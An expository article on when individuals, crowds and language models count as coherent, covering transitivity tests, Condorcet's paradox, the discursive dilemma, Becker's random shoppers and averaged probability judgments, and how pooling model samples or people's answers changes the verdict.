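# Individual and aggregate coherence when people are compared with language models

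## What coherence means for one person, a crowd and a language model

In the study of judgment and decision-making, a set of choices or judgments is coherent if it follows a stated rule. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to fish and fish to soup breaks the rule that preferences should fit a single ranking. Each preference is reasonable by itself, and no outside fact could show which one to correct. Psychologists and economists have looked for such inconsistencies in people since at least the 1950s. More recently, researchers have given the same tasks to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They often report whether the people or the models were more coherent.

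Comparing the coherence of people and language models requires deciding what counts as one subject. A thousand answers can come from one person asked repeatedly or from a survey of a thousand people asked once each, and a thousand answers from a language model might resemble either. The decision matters because combining answers can make them look more or less coherent.

### Rankings and choice probabilities

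Most of the research concerns transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, explain why decision theorists give the rule so much weight. If a person can compare every pair of options and the comparisons are transitive, each option can be given a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher one. Economists call this assignment a utility function. If the comparisons run in a circle, no such numbers exist. The "money pump" is a practical objection to circular preferences. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and starts with z, would pay a little to exchange it for y, a little more to exchange y for x, and a little more to get z back.

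Real respondents do not choose the same way every time, so researchers work with choice probabilities. P(xy) is how often a respondent chooses x over y, so 0.6 means six times in ten. If the respondent has to pick one of the two, P(yx) is 1 − P(xy). In the best-known experiment of this type, from 1969, Amos Tversky showed each of eight students all ten pairs of five gambles, 20 times per pair, with other questions in between so that the students would not just repeat a remembered answer.

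When forced to choose, a person who does not care which of two gambles they get will name each about half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) warn in *Transitivity of Preferences* that choice probabilities near one half easily produce circular choices by accident when there are few trials.

### One set of answers, one respondent, a population

The simplest test uses a single set of answers, in which a respondent compares each pair of options once. With three options there are three pairs and eight possible patterns of answers. Six patterns fit a ranking and two are circular, so a respondent who answered by coin toss would look transitive three times in four. The test gets harder to pass by chance as options are added. With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns fit a ranking.

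A researcher can instead ask one respondent the same questions repeatedly, as Tversky did. The choice probabilities then describe how that respondent's answers vary. Regenwetter and colleagues distinguish a person whose preferences change over time from one whose preferences contradict one another at a given time, and only the second violates transitivity. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports the first pattern but not the second in people with injuries low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Participants chose between each pair of five items up to 15 times.

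The third possibility is a population whose members each answer once. Here P(xy) is the share of people who choose x over y. A share of 0.6 may mean that 60 people in 100 firmly prefer x and 40 firmly prefer y, or that all 100 are unsure and lean slightly towards x. The share alone doesn't distinguish these cases or show which answers to different questions came from the same person.

Figures like these come from pooling, which means averaging or counting together answers from different people, prompts or samples before testing them. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, describes pooling with an aggregation rule. List's *Social Choice Theory* defines this as a function that gives one collective decision for every possible combination of individual votes. Under majority rule, for instance, a vote for x counts as 1 and a vote for y as −1, and x wins if the sum is above zero.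 Averaging also preserves the size of the majority, but both methods lose track of which answers came from the same person. Testing each respondent and counting how many pass is therefore a different procedure from pooling their answers and testing the result once.

### Two tests of transitivity

Transitivity is a rule about definite preferences, so applying it to choice probabilities, which are matters of degree, requires an extra assumption. Two such assumptions are in common use, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same probabilities.

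Weak stochastic transitivity holds if the majority choices over all pairs fit one ranking. That is, whenever P(xy) and P(yz) are both at least one half, P(xz) must be too. Some papers call this the weak utility model. It suits a respondent who has one fixed ranking and errs less than half the time on any pair. It is also crude because, as Regenwetter and colleagues point out, it does not distinguish a choice probability of 0.500001 from one of 1.

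The same authors use an invented example to show how weak stochastic transitivity can mislead. A doctoral student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places, A, B and C. She picks A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a circle, so the student doubts her rationality. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking by distance is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Her preferences are transitive at every moment, and the circle appears only when the student combines her choices across days. Voting theorists know the same pattern from elections, where majority preferences can form a circle even though each voter's ranking is transitive.

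The mixture condition allows for advisers like her. It holds if the choice probabilities could come from drawing a ranking at random from some set of rankings, with any weights on the rankings; papers also call it the general random utility model or the mixture model of transitive preference. P(xy) is then the total weight of the rankings that place x above y. For three options the condition reduces to one line:

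0 ≤ P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

For a single ranking, let each of the statements "x above y", "y above z" and "x above z" count as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The ranking's score is the sum of the first two values minus the third. If the first two statements are true, so is the third, and the score is 1. If the first two are both false, the third is false too, and the score is 0. If only one of them is true, the score is 1 or 0 depending on the third. Every ranking therefore scores 0 or 1, so a weighted average of rankings must score from 0 to 1. A circular preference scores 2 or −1. With up to five options, checking every set of three in this way is enough. Larger sets require further inequalities, which Wasson and colleagues had to deal with because they studied seven moral principles.

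Passing one test doesn't imply passing the other, and Wasson and colleagues give a counterexample for each direction. If P(xy) = 0.6, P(yz) = 0.6 and P(xz) = 0.4, the majority prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, so weak stochastic transitivity fails. The sum is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the mixture condition holds. One blend that gives these numbers is 40% of the ranking xyz and 20% each of yzx, zxy and zyx.

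Now let P(xy) = 1, P(yz) = 1 and P(xz) = 0.5. Weak stochastic transitivity holds, because the majority choices fit the ranking xyz and the test permits the tie between x and z. But the sum is 1.5, so the mixture condition fails. Somebody who always ranks x above y and y above z must have the ranking xyz, and so should choose x over z every time.

Regenwetter and colleagues give a less stark example, a second adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices don't fit any mix of rankings, although he looks more sensible than the first adviser. If at most 10% of his rankings put B above A and at most 10% put C above B, then at least 80% run A, B, C, and he should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The table compares these cases with one that passes both tests and one that fails both.

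| P(xy) | P(yz) | P(xz) | Weak stochastic transitivity | P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) | Mixture condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | 0.8 | holds |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | holds | 1.5 | fails |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | holds | 1.1 | fails |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | holds | 1.0 | holds |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | fails | 2.0 | fails |

These verdicts assume that the probabilities are exact. With human data they are estimates from a few dozen trials, so a researcher also needs a statistical test of whether a sum of 1.1, for example, could be due to chance. Passing shows only that some blend of rankings could have produced the numbers.

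### Coherent spending and coherent probabilities

Comparisons of people with models also use two other rules. A shopper's spending is consistent in the sense of revealed preference if a single utility function could account for everything they buy as prices and budgets change. A shopper breaks this rule by buying bundle a when b was affordable, and then buying b when a would have cost less. Probability judgments are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain must give a 30% chance of no rain, and cannot rate rain with thunder as more likely than rain.

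### How a language model answers, and whom the answers belong to

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words, single characters or numbers. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token comes next. A sampling procedure draws one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows the computed probabilities, and a random seed determines which token is drawn. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers in two new conversations, and each answer is called a sample.

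Researchers can read a language model's choice probabilities directly, which they can never do with people. If the prompt tells the model to reply with only "1" or "2", the probabilities of those two tokens are the choice probabilities, and the researcher doesn't need to draw any samples. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, did this for 20 models choosing between gambles, and Wasson and colleagues did it for five models choosing between moral wrongs. But some companies do not disclose the probabilities, which is why Wasson and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude. Wasson and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, since they could not extract the probabilities after deliberation. For a model that reasons before it answers, the researcher has to ask many times and count the answers,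 as Tversky did. Even an exact probability applies only to one wording of one question.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) describe two possibilities. GPT-4 might be one individual whose answers vary a little, or its probabilities might describe a population from which each sample draws one member. Earlier work was split between these views, so they tried both. In one experiment, they treated each model as a single respondent among about a million people who had taken the same personality questionnaire online. In another, they collected 100 completed questionnaires per model and setting and analysed them like answers from 100 people. For this second experiment, they had to give the model personas (short descriptions of a person to answer as) or fix its first answer in advance. Otherwise the answers varied too little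 for the analysis, even at higher temperatures, which is evidence against treating plain repeated samples as a crowd.

Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, argues against simply treating a model's samples as answers from different people or as one person's repeated answers. Samples from fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's distribution of answers, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are, because they all come from the same network with the same training. If training left the model with an odd view of some question, a thousand samples will tend to repeat it, whereas a thousand people with different upbringings are less likely to share it. Treating 1,000 samples as 1,000 participants therefore makes the result look far more certain than it is. In Lin's view, averaging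 them as one person's repeated answers is no safer by default, since that also relies on an assumption from research on humans that nobody has justified for models.

Lin's companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), gives a rule for counting independent units. A person who reads 40 sentences in an experiment yields 40 observations but is still one participant, and the same applies to a model that answers 40 prompts in one session. The independent unit depends on the design. It is the model in a comparison of several models, the wording in a study of prompts, and the session in a test of repeatability. Researchers do not always count this way. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), a study of how people and models apply rules such as a ban on vehicles in a park, had 115 usable human respondents and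 240 separate instances of each of four models. Each person and each instance received a full set of 16 cases.

Statistical care of this sort stops a researcher from claiming too much precision, but it doesn't determine which test of coherence to apply. Suppose a model chooses x over y with probability 0.6, y over z with probability 0.6, and x over z with probability 0.4. A researcher who treats the model as a single judge with one ranking and occasional slips will conclude that its preferences are circular and therefore incoherent. A researcher who treats it as a population can explain the same figures with 100 people who each have a coherent ranking, 40 with xyz and 20 each with yzx, zxy and zyx.

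## How consistent people can form an inconsistent crowd

The adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place seems to choose in a circle because she ranks the places differently on different days. Replacing her three days with three groups of voters gives a puzzle that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. One third of the voters rank three candidates x, y, z from best to worst, another third rank them y, z, x, and the last third rank them z, x, y.

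| Voters | Ranking | x or y? | y or z? | x or z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | xyz | x | y | x |
| Second third | yzx | y | y | z |
| Last third | zxy | x | z | z |
| Majority | none | x, by 2/3 | y, by 2/3 | z, by 2/3 |

Every candidate loses to one of the others by two votes to one, although each voter's preferences are consistent. In a committee, this gives power to whoever sets the order of voting. If the committee first chooses between x and y and then puts the winner against z, z wins. If it starts with y and z, x wins, and if it starts with x and z, y wins.

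Other voting methods have problems too. As List recounts, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method for combining the rankings of two or more people over three or more options satisfies five plausible conditions. The method must accept any combination of rankings, always produce a group ranking, and put x above y if everybody does. Its comparison of x with y must depend only on how the members compare those two, and no single member may dictate the result. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, never produces a circle, but it breaks the condition on comparing two options. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example in which 60% of voters rank the candidates a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to b, but with two points for first place and one for second, b beats a by 140 points to 120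 for every 100 voters. If c drops out, a wins, even though no voter has changed their ranking of a and b.

### Why averaging preserves one rule and breaks the other

In Condorcet's case, P(xy) and P(yz) are 2/3 and P(xz) is 1/3. Weak stochastic transitivity fails because majorities prefer x to y and y to z, but only a minority prefers x to z. The mixture condition holds because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest value it allows.

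*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), the technical companion to the article by Regenwetter and colleagues, explains the difference geometrically. It treats the three choice probabilities P(xy), P(yz) and P(xz) as the coordinates of a point in a unit cube. A person who always follows one ranking is represented by a corner, such as (1, 1, 1) for xyz, (0, 1, 0) for yzx and (1, 0, 0) for zxy. The two corners that match no ranking, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), represent the circular patterns.

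Pooling people means averaging their points. The mixture condition allows exactly the weighted averages of the six ranking corners. These form a convex set, which means that any average of points in the set is also in the set. The formula gives the same result, because a crowd's score is the average of its members' scores, which all lie between 0 and 1. A crowd of people like the adviser, who each switch between rankings, also passes. The argument holds for any number of options, but the condition gets harder to check. Five options require 20 inequalities of this kind, while a full description for seven takes 87,472.

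Weak stochastic transitivity allows a different region. Halving the cube along each of its three dimensions gives eight smaller cubes, one at each corner. The rule allows the six at the rankings and forbids the two at the circular patterns. The allowed region is not convex, so an average of allowed points can fall in a forbidden cube. Condorcet's three groups of voters are at three allowed corners, but their average, (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), is in the forbidden cube at (1, 1, 0).

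The mixture condition also limits how strong such a circle can be. Since P(zx) is 1 − P(xz), the condition means that P(xy), P(yz) and P(zx) add up to at most 2, so the three majorities cannot all exceed two thirds. If 70% of a crowd prefer x to y, 70% prefer y to z and 70% prefer z to x, some members must be choosing in a circle themselves. Averages of rankings can reach only a sixth of the volume of each forbidden cube.

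Pooled data from experiments mostly stay within this limit. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled choices across participants, many from studies designed to produce circular choices. The pooled shares violated the mixture condition in 12 data sets. Only four of these violations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. The researchers put little weight on this result because some studies let participants change earlier answers, which undermines the statistical test.

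The same reasoning applies to a single respondent. Tversky counted a student as preferring x to y if she chose x more than half the time. This applies Condorcet's majority rule to her trials, so the resulting preferences can be circular. Some researchers explain a language model's circular choices the same way.

Pooling may also happen inside a single decision. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that utility theory fails to describe many people's economic preferences even approximately. He cited circular preferences in experiments and a theory that predicts them when people judge options on many criteria. Suppose someone looking for a flat ranks three flats xyz by rent, yzx by size and zxy by location, and always takes the flat that is better on two of the three criteria. She chooses x over y, y over z and z over x every time. Her choice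 probabilities are (1, 1, 0), which break both the mixture condition and weak stochastic transitivity. The adviser uses one ranking at a time, but the flat hunter combines her rankings before each choice, and her preferences really are circular.

### Judgments, spending and theories of choice

Combining consistent people's yes-or-no judgments can also produce an inconsistent result. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, an online essay on the work of the philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List, describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. By law, he broke it if he had a duty not to do something and did it anyway.

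| | Had the duty? | Did the act? | Broke the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge's verdict follows from his own findings, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the court votes on the verdict, the defendant wins, and if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, he loses. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. When questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike, decide every question by the same rule using only the members' answers to that question, and always produce complete and consistent group judgments.

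One reader of the essay objected that there is no such thing as "the" majority, because different judges make up the majority on each question. He thought the court should just vote on the verdict, and that nobody should expect the premises a majority accepts to imply it. This is a fair reply where only the verdict matters, but it is less helpful to a panel that has to give reasons, because the reasons a majority accepts may support the opposite verdict.

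The shares of "yes" votes are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the same numbers as in Condorcet's case, and they are coherent as probabilities. They are the probabilities that would hold if the three judges' views of the facts were equally likely to be right. The contradiction appears only when the court rounds each share to a yes or a no. Averaging coherent probability judgments always gives coherent ones, because the laws of probability, like the mixture condition, define a convex set.

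Averaging does not preserve other properties, such as independence. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two unrelated events a 90% chance, and so gives 81% to both happening, while another gives each event 10% and both 1%. Their averages are 50% for each event and 41% for both. Each forecaster treated the events as independent, but the averages make them look strongly connected, because two independent events at 50% would have only a 25% chance of both happening.

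A similar problem arises with spending. Two flatmates, Anna and Ben, each spend 12 euros a week on tea and coffee. Anna buys six teas first and spends the rest on coffee. Ben buys six coffees first and spends the rest on tea.

| | Prices | Anna | Ben | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | tea 2, coffee 1 | 6 teas | 3 teas, 6 coffees | 9 teas, 6 coffees |
| Week 2 | tea 1, coffee 2 | 6 teas, 3 coffees | 6 coffees | 6 teas, 9 coffees |

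Each flatmate follows a consistent rule. Together they spend 24 euros each week, and in each week the other week's basket would have cost only 21. If a single shopper had bought both baskets, her choices would contradict each other. The total doesn't show that the change in prices made Anna better off and Ben worse off, or that they spend extra money on different things.

Between 1972 and 1974 the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that rational consumers can together produce almost any pattern of total excess demand, meaning how much of each good consumers want at given prices beyond what they already own. If every consumer is rational in the standard sense, total excess demand does not jump as prices change, it depends only on relative prices, and the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell. For any pattern that meets these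 conditions, as long as no price comes too close to zero, a theorist can construct a set of rational consumers who would produce it, using only as many consumers as there are goods. Because the consumers are invented to fit the pattern, the result does not show that real markets behave strangely. It does show that odd behaviour in a market as a whole is not enough to prove that any consumer is irrational.

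Pooled data may lead researchers to support the wrong theory of choice. Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021), in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences*, warn that people who all satisfy one theory can behave as a group as if they satisfied a competing one. Larger samples, better data and replications do not help, because the distortion is in the population itself. Suppose, for example, that one person halves the value of a payment for each year of delay, and another reduces it by 10% a year. Offered £100 or £135 a year later, the first always takes the £100 and the second always waits, however far off both payments are. On average, they value £100 today at 100 and £135 in a year at 94.50, which favours the immediate payment. But they value £100 in two years at 53 and £135 in three years at about 58, which favours waiting. This reversal is the usual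 evidence for present bias, a special pull towards immediate rewards, which neither person has.

In 2006 Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argued for the priority heuristic, a rule by which people compare gambles on one feature at a time and stop at the first big enough difference. The heuristic predicts circular choices in some cases, and its supporters favoured it because it predicted more of the majority choices in their data than other theories did. Regenwetter and colleagues object that, with three gambles, the majority choices could match the predicted circle perfectly even if no participant used the heuristic.

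### Why majority cycles are rare in elections

Condorcet's circle arises only with certain mixes of opinion. It cannot arise when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed along a line, such as from left to right in politics, and each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black and Arrow established this, as *May's theorem in one dimension* recounts.

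The reason is easiest to see with an odd number of voters lined up by their favourite options. The middle voter's favourite beats any option to its right, because she and everyone to her left prefer it, and beats any option to its left, because she and everyone to her right prefer it. With this winner removed, the remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so the same argument gives a runner-up, and repeating it puts all the options in order. Condorcet's three candidates cannot be lined up this way, because voters with single-peaked preferences never rank the middle option last, and each of x, y and z comes last for a third of the voters.

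The result depends on the options lying on a single line. If voters care about both taxes and immigration, for instance, single-peaked preferences on each issue are not enough to guarantee it. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options vary in several dimensions, majority cycles generally spread over the whole space. A series of majority votes can then lead from almost any option to almost any other.

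Surveys of voters in real elections show few majority cycles. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, with about 424,000 respondents. They ranked each respondent's preferences from ratings of up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. In these rankings, all 212 parliamentary elections had a majority winner, as did all but one of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was a cycle in Peru in 2011, which disappeared when they weighted the answers to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates and found five majority cycles, or 0.06%. If voters ranked three candidates at random, a large electorate would produce a cycle about 9% of the time. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* also reports that samples drawn from national election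 surveys in Germany, France and the United States rarely contain cycles.

However, voters do not all judge parties along a single line. In 83% of the elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three underlying dimensions to account for the ratings. Rough agreement on a left–right order seems to be enough to keep the crowd consistent. Ratings fell clearly as a party's distance from the respondent on the left–right scale grew, and respondents ranked centrist parties last much less often than the parties on either side.

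The closest three-way contest, in the Netherlands in 2017, shows how hard it is to produce a cycle even when majorities are small. The centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. D66 also beat the Greens, so reversing the first two results would create a cycle. The simplest way to reverse them would be to add 16 respondents who ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, but only 50 of the 938 people in the sample held that ranking.

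These figures cover national elections, where parties and candidates tend to differ along a few familiar lines of conflict. Even so, earlier studies found probable cycles in the 1994 Danish election and the 2016 American presidential election.

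## How inconsistent people can form a consistent crowd

Majority voting can also hide contradictions. Suppose three people compare four options, a, b, c and d, two at a time. Each answers as if ranking the options abcd, except on one pair. The first reverses a and c, the second b and d, and the third a and d. Each person's choices then contain a cycle. The first, for example, prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. But at least two of the three people follow the order abcd on every pair, so the majority's choices are consistent.

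| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b? | a | a | a | a, by 3 to 0 |
| b or c? | b | b | b | b, by 3 to 0 |
| c or d? | c | c | c | c, by 3 to 0 |
| a or c? | **c** | a | a | a, by 2 to 1 |
| b or d? | b | **d** | b | b, by 2 to 1 |
| a or d? | a | a | **d** | a, by 2 to 1 |

Three people can each have circular preferences among four options and still form a consistent majority. Suppose the first prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. The second prefers b to c, c to d and d to b, and the third prefers a to b, b to d and d to a. The majority choices fit the ranking a, b, c, d on all six pairs, because no two people reverse the same pair and the other two outvote each reversal.

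With only three options, people who all choose in a circle can't form a consistent crowd. There are only two circular patterns, and they disagree on every pair, so the more common one wins all three votes.

The group of three satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but not the mixture condition. P(ab) and P(bc) are both 1 and P(ac) is 2/3, so P(ab) + P(bc) − P(ac) = 1 + 1 − 2/3 = 4/3, which is above the limit of 1.

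Some populations of people with circular preferences pass both tests. Suppose half the members prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and the other half have exactly the opposite preferences. Every choice probability is then 0.5. Weak stochastic transitivity holds because it permits ties, and the mixture condition holds because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. A population spread evenly over the six possible rankings would give the same probabilities, and so would one that answered by tossing coins. A larger survey wouldn't help, because the true shares are identical. The three populations can be distinguished only by looking at each person's three answers together. Everybody chooses in a circle in the first population, nobody does in the second, and one person in four does among the coin-tossers.

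This can happen even when all the circles run in the same direction. If 49% of a population prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, while the other 51% rank the options zyx, then P(xy) and P(yz) are 0.49 and P(xz) is 0. The majority choices fit the ranking zyx, and the sum for the mixture condition is 0.98, so the population passes both tests although nearly half its members have circular preferences.

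### Random shoppers

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that something similar happens with spending. He imagined consumers who choose at random among the bundles that use up their money. Suppose each has 100 a week to spend on rice and beans. In the first week rice costs 10 and beans cost 20, and in the second week the prices are swapped. Each week, every consumer picks a point on the budget line, the set of bundles that cost exactly 100, with all points equally likely.

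A consumer who buys 2 units of rice and 4 of beans in the first week, and 4 of rice and 2 of beans in the second, breaks the rule of revealed preference. Each week he passed over the other week's bundle, even though it would have cost only 80, less than he spent.

The first week's bundle is cheaper at the second week's prices only if it contains less than 3⅓ units of rice. Consumers can buy anything from 0 to 10 units that week, so a third of them choose such a bundle. By the same reasoning, a third choose a second-week bundle that would have been cheaper in the first week. The choices are independent, so one consumer in nine does both and makes inconsistent choices.

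Among a million random shoppers, about 111,000 contradict themselves, but the average purchases are consistent. On average, the shoppers buy 5 units of rice and 2.5 of beans in the first week, and 2.5 of rice and 5 of beans in the second. These averages don't contradict each other because each bundle would have cost 125 in the other week, more than they had to spend. They are exactly what a rational consumer would buy if she always spent half her money on each good.

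The budget produces the orderly result. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) explains that when onions become more expensive, a given sum can buy fewer of them, so even a randomly filled basket will contain fewer on average.

Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, proves a more general version in a few lines. Let α be the share of income that a consumer happens to spend on rice. The consumer buys α × income ÷ price of rice, so the average quantity is the average α × income ÷ price. A rational consumer who always spent that average share on rice would buy the same amounts as the average consumer. Nothing else about the distribution of α affects the average quantities. Suppose each consumer tosses a coin every week and spends everything on either rice or beans. A quarter of them now contradict themselves, by buying only beans when beans are expensive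 and then only rice when rice is expensive, but the average quantities are the same as before.

Peck's algebra assumes that the distribution of α stays the same when prices change. Suppose that consumers take a high price as a sign of quality and spend, on average, 90% of their money on whichever good costs more. The average bundle is then 1 unit of rice and 4.5 of beans in the first week, and 4.5 of rice and 1 of beans in the second. Each bundle would have cost only 65 in the other week, so the crowd's choices are inconsistent however many people are in it.

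Peck also points out that Becker's model can describe one person who makes many random choices or a large population whose members are all alike. The average bundle is the same in both cases.

Eight out of nine random shoppers pass this test by luck, so it is a weak test of an individual. The share who pass depends on the prices. *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference* (Hammond and Traub, 2012) gives an example in which the two goods cost 1.25 and 1 before the prices swap. A shopper whose first bundle would be cheaper at the new prices then has a 4 in 9 chance of contradicting it, so about a fifth of random shoppers contradict themselves overall. To make the test harder, Hammond and Traub built each student's later budgets around that student's earlier choices. Only 49% of their 41 students' choices satisfied the rule exactly.

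Becker thought his result defended standard economics, since markets would behave as if consumers were rational even if they were not. But *Of Microfoundations* argues that if budgets alone make demand fall as prices rise, then falling demand is no evidence that people are satisfying their preferences, and economists cannot use it to work out how well off people are. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* also finds Becker's defence weak, and argues that it has had a bad influence on the design of experiments. The criticism seems right about individuals, because we can infer little about them from market demand. Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that rational consumers can produce strange market demand, and Becker showed that random ones can produce sensible market demand.

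### Probability judgments that cancel out

Some of the incoherence in people's probability judgments also disappears when the judgments are averaged. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. In some versions, more than 80% of participants thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller. This is the conjunction fallacy, the same mistake as rating rain with thunder as more likely than rain.

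Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, note that a group's average can break the conjunction rule even when few members do, and can obey it even when many members break it. If 30 people in 100 rate the joint event 5 points above the single event and the other 70 rate it 20 points below, the average rating is 12.5 points below, so the average obeys the rule. Something similar seems to happen when researchers ask how many women in a group resembling Linda are bank tellers, instead of asking for a probability. Typically 20% to 40% of people still commit the fallacy, but the averages may not show it.

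Costello and Watts explain such errors with a simple model of memory. To judge how often it is frosty, a person goes through the days she remembers and counts the frosty ones, but she misreads each day, frosty or not, with probability d. If the true probability is P, her estimate averages (1 − 2d)P + d.

For example, suppose someone remembers 100 days, of which 20 were frosty, 60 were cloudy and 10 were both, and that she misreads a quarter of them. On average she will miss 5 of the 20 frosty days and wrongly count 20 of the other 80, so her average estimate will be 35 frosty days.

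| | True number of days | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Frosty | 20 | 35 |
| Cloudy | 60 | 55 |
| Frosty and cloudy | 10 | 30 |
| Frosty or cloudy (or both) | 70 | 60 |

All four estimates are wrong, because misreading pulls them towards 50. But they obey one of the laws of probability exactly. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The true figures give 20 + 60 − 10 − 70 = 0, and the average estimates give 35 + 55 − 30 − 60 = 0. Misreading makes each average estimate equal to the true probability multiplied by 1 − 2d, plus d. The formula adds two estimates and subtracts the other two, so the d's cancel. The remaining parts cancel because the true probabilities do.

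Any single set of estimates varies randomly around these averages. The averages for "frosty" and "frosty and cloudy" are only 5 points apart, so the person in the example would put the two estimates in the wrong order roughly one time in five.

To test the model, Costello and Watts used data from 83 people who had judged the chances of different kinds of weather on a random day in Ireland, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 12 pairs of events, participants rated "both" above one of the single events in 49% of cases, and "either" below one of them in 51%. Each person's four judgments for a pair gave one value of the sum that should be zero, making 996 values in all. Their standard deviation was 27.1, so a typical value was roughly 20 points off, but their average was 0.66.

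The second experiment, with 66 students and nine pairs of events, agreed less well with the predicted value of zero. The same sum averaged −3.90, and another combination that should be zero, P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B), averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts combine the two and get −0.01, but this is partly because deviations in opposite directions cancelled. If the 594 values were independent, an average of −3.90 would be more than three standard errors from zero. Each student supplied nine of them, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

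Averaged estimates still violate some laws of probability. Every frosty day is either cloudy or not cloudy, so P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) should also be zero. But misreading adds d twice and subtracts it only once, which leaves one d over. For four sums of this kind, the same students' averages were between 22.5 and 26.5 points. For two sums that leave 2d over, they were 48.7 and 52.7. Asking more students would only measure these violations more precisely.

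Costello and Watts conclude that people reason according to probability theory and that random noise causes the biases, but the averages alone can't establish this. In a different account, proposed by Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues in 2009, people estimate "both" by taking a weighted average of the two single probabilities that leans towards the lower one, and "either" by taking one that leans towards the higher. Suppose someone uses weights of 80% and 20% and thinks frost has a 20% chance and cloud 60%. She will give 28% to both and 52% to either. She has committed two fallacies, but 20 + 60 − 28 − 52 = 0. Her rule also leaves a remainder of 32 points in each of the four sums where the noise model leaves d, and 64 in the two where it leaves 2d. Chen and colleagues warn about this problem, in which people who follow one theory look, on average, as though they follow another.

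Costello and Watts do have evidence from individuals against the weighted-average rule. The rule would produce a conjunction fallacy for almost every pair of events unless the estimates were noisy, and people commit the fallacy for only some pairs. If noise prevents the other fallacies, noisier people should commit fewer of them. But students with larger leftover sums, which Costello and Watts take as a measure of noise, committed more (a correlation of 0.57). This is good evidence only if the leftover sums measure noise, and the weighted-average rule produces leftover sums even without noise.

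### When errors cancel

Averaging removes errors if they are independent and do not share a direction. Suppose 101 people all rank four options in the order abcd, but each slips on any given comparison 20% of the time. If the slips are independent, about 43% of them will make circular choices somewhere among the six pairs. The majority, however, has less than a one in a billion chance of getting even one pair wrong. The group chooses the higher-ranked option with probability close to 0.8 in every pair, so it also satisfies the mixture condition. Averaging a language model's choices over many prompts can make circular choices disappear in the same way.

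Suppose that 100 of these people copy their answers from the remaining one. Each person still makes mistakes as often as before, but the majority's answers are now just that person's answers, which have a 43% chance of being circular. Or suppose that everyone answers separately, but a confusing question leads 70% of them to choose c over a. The majority then prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and a bigger crowd makes this result more certain.

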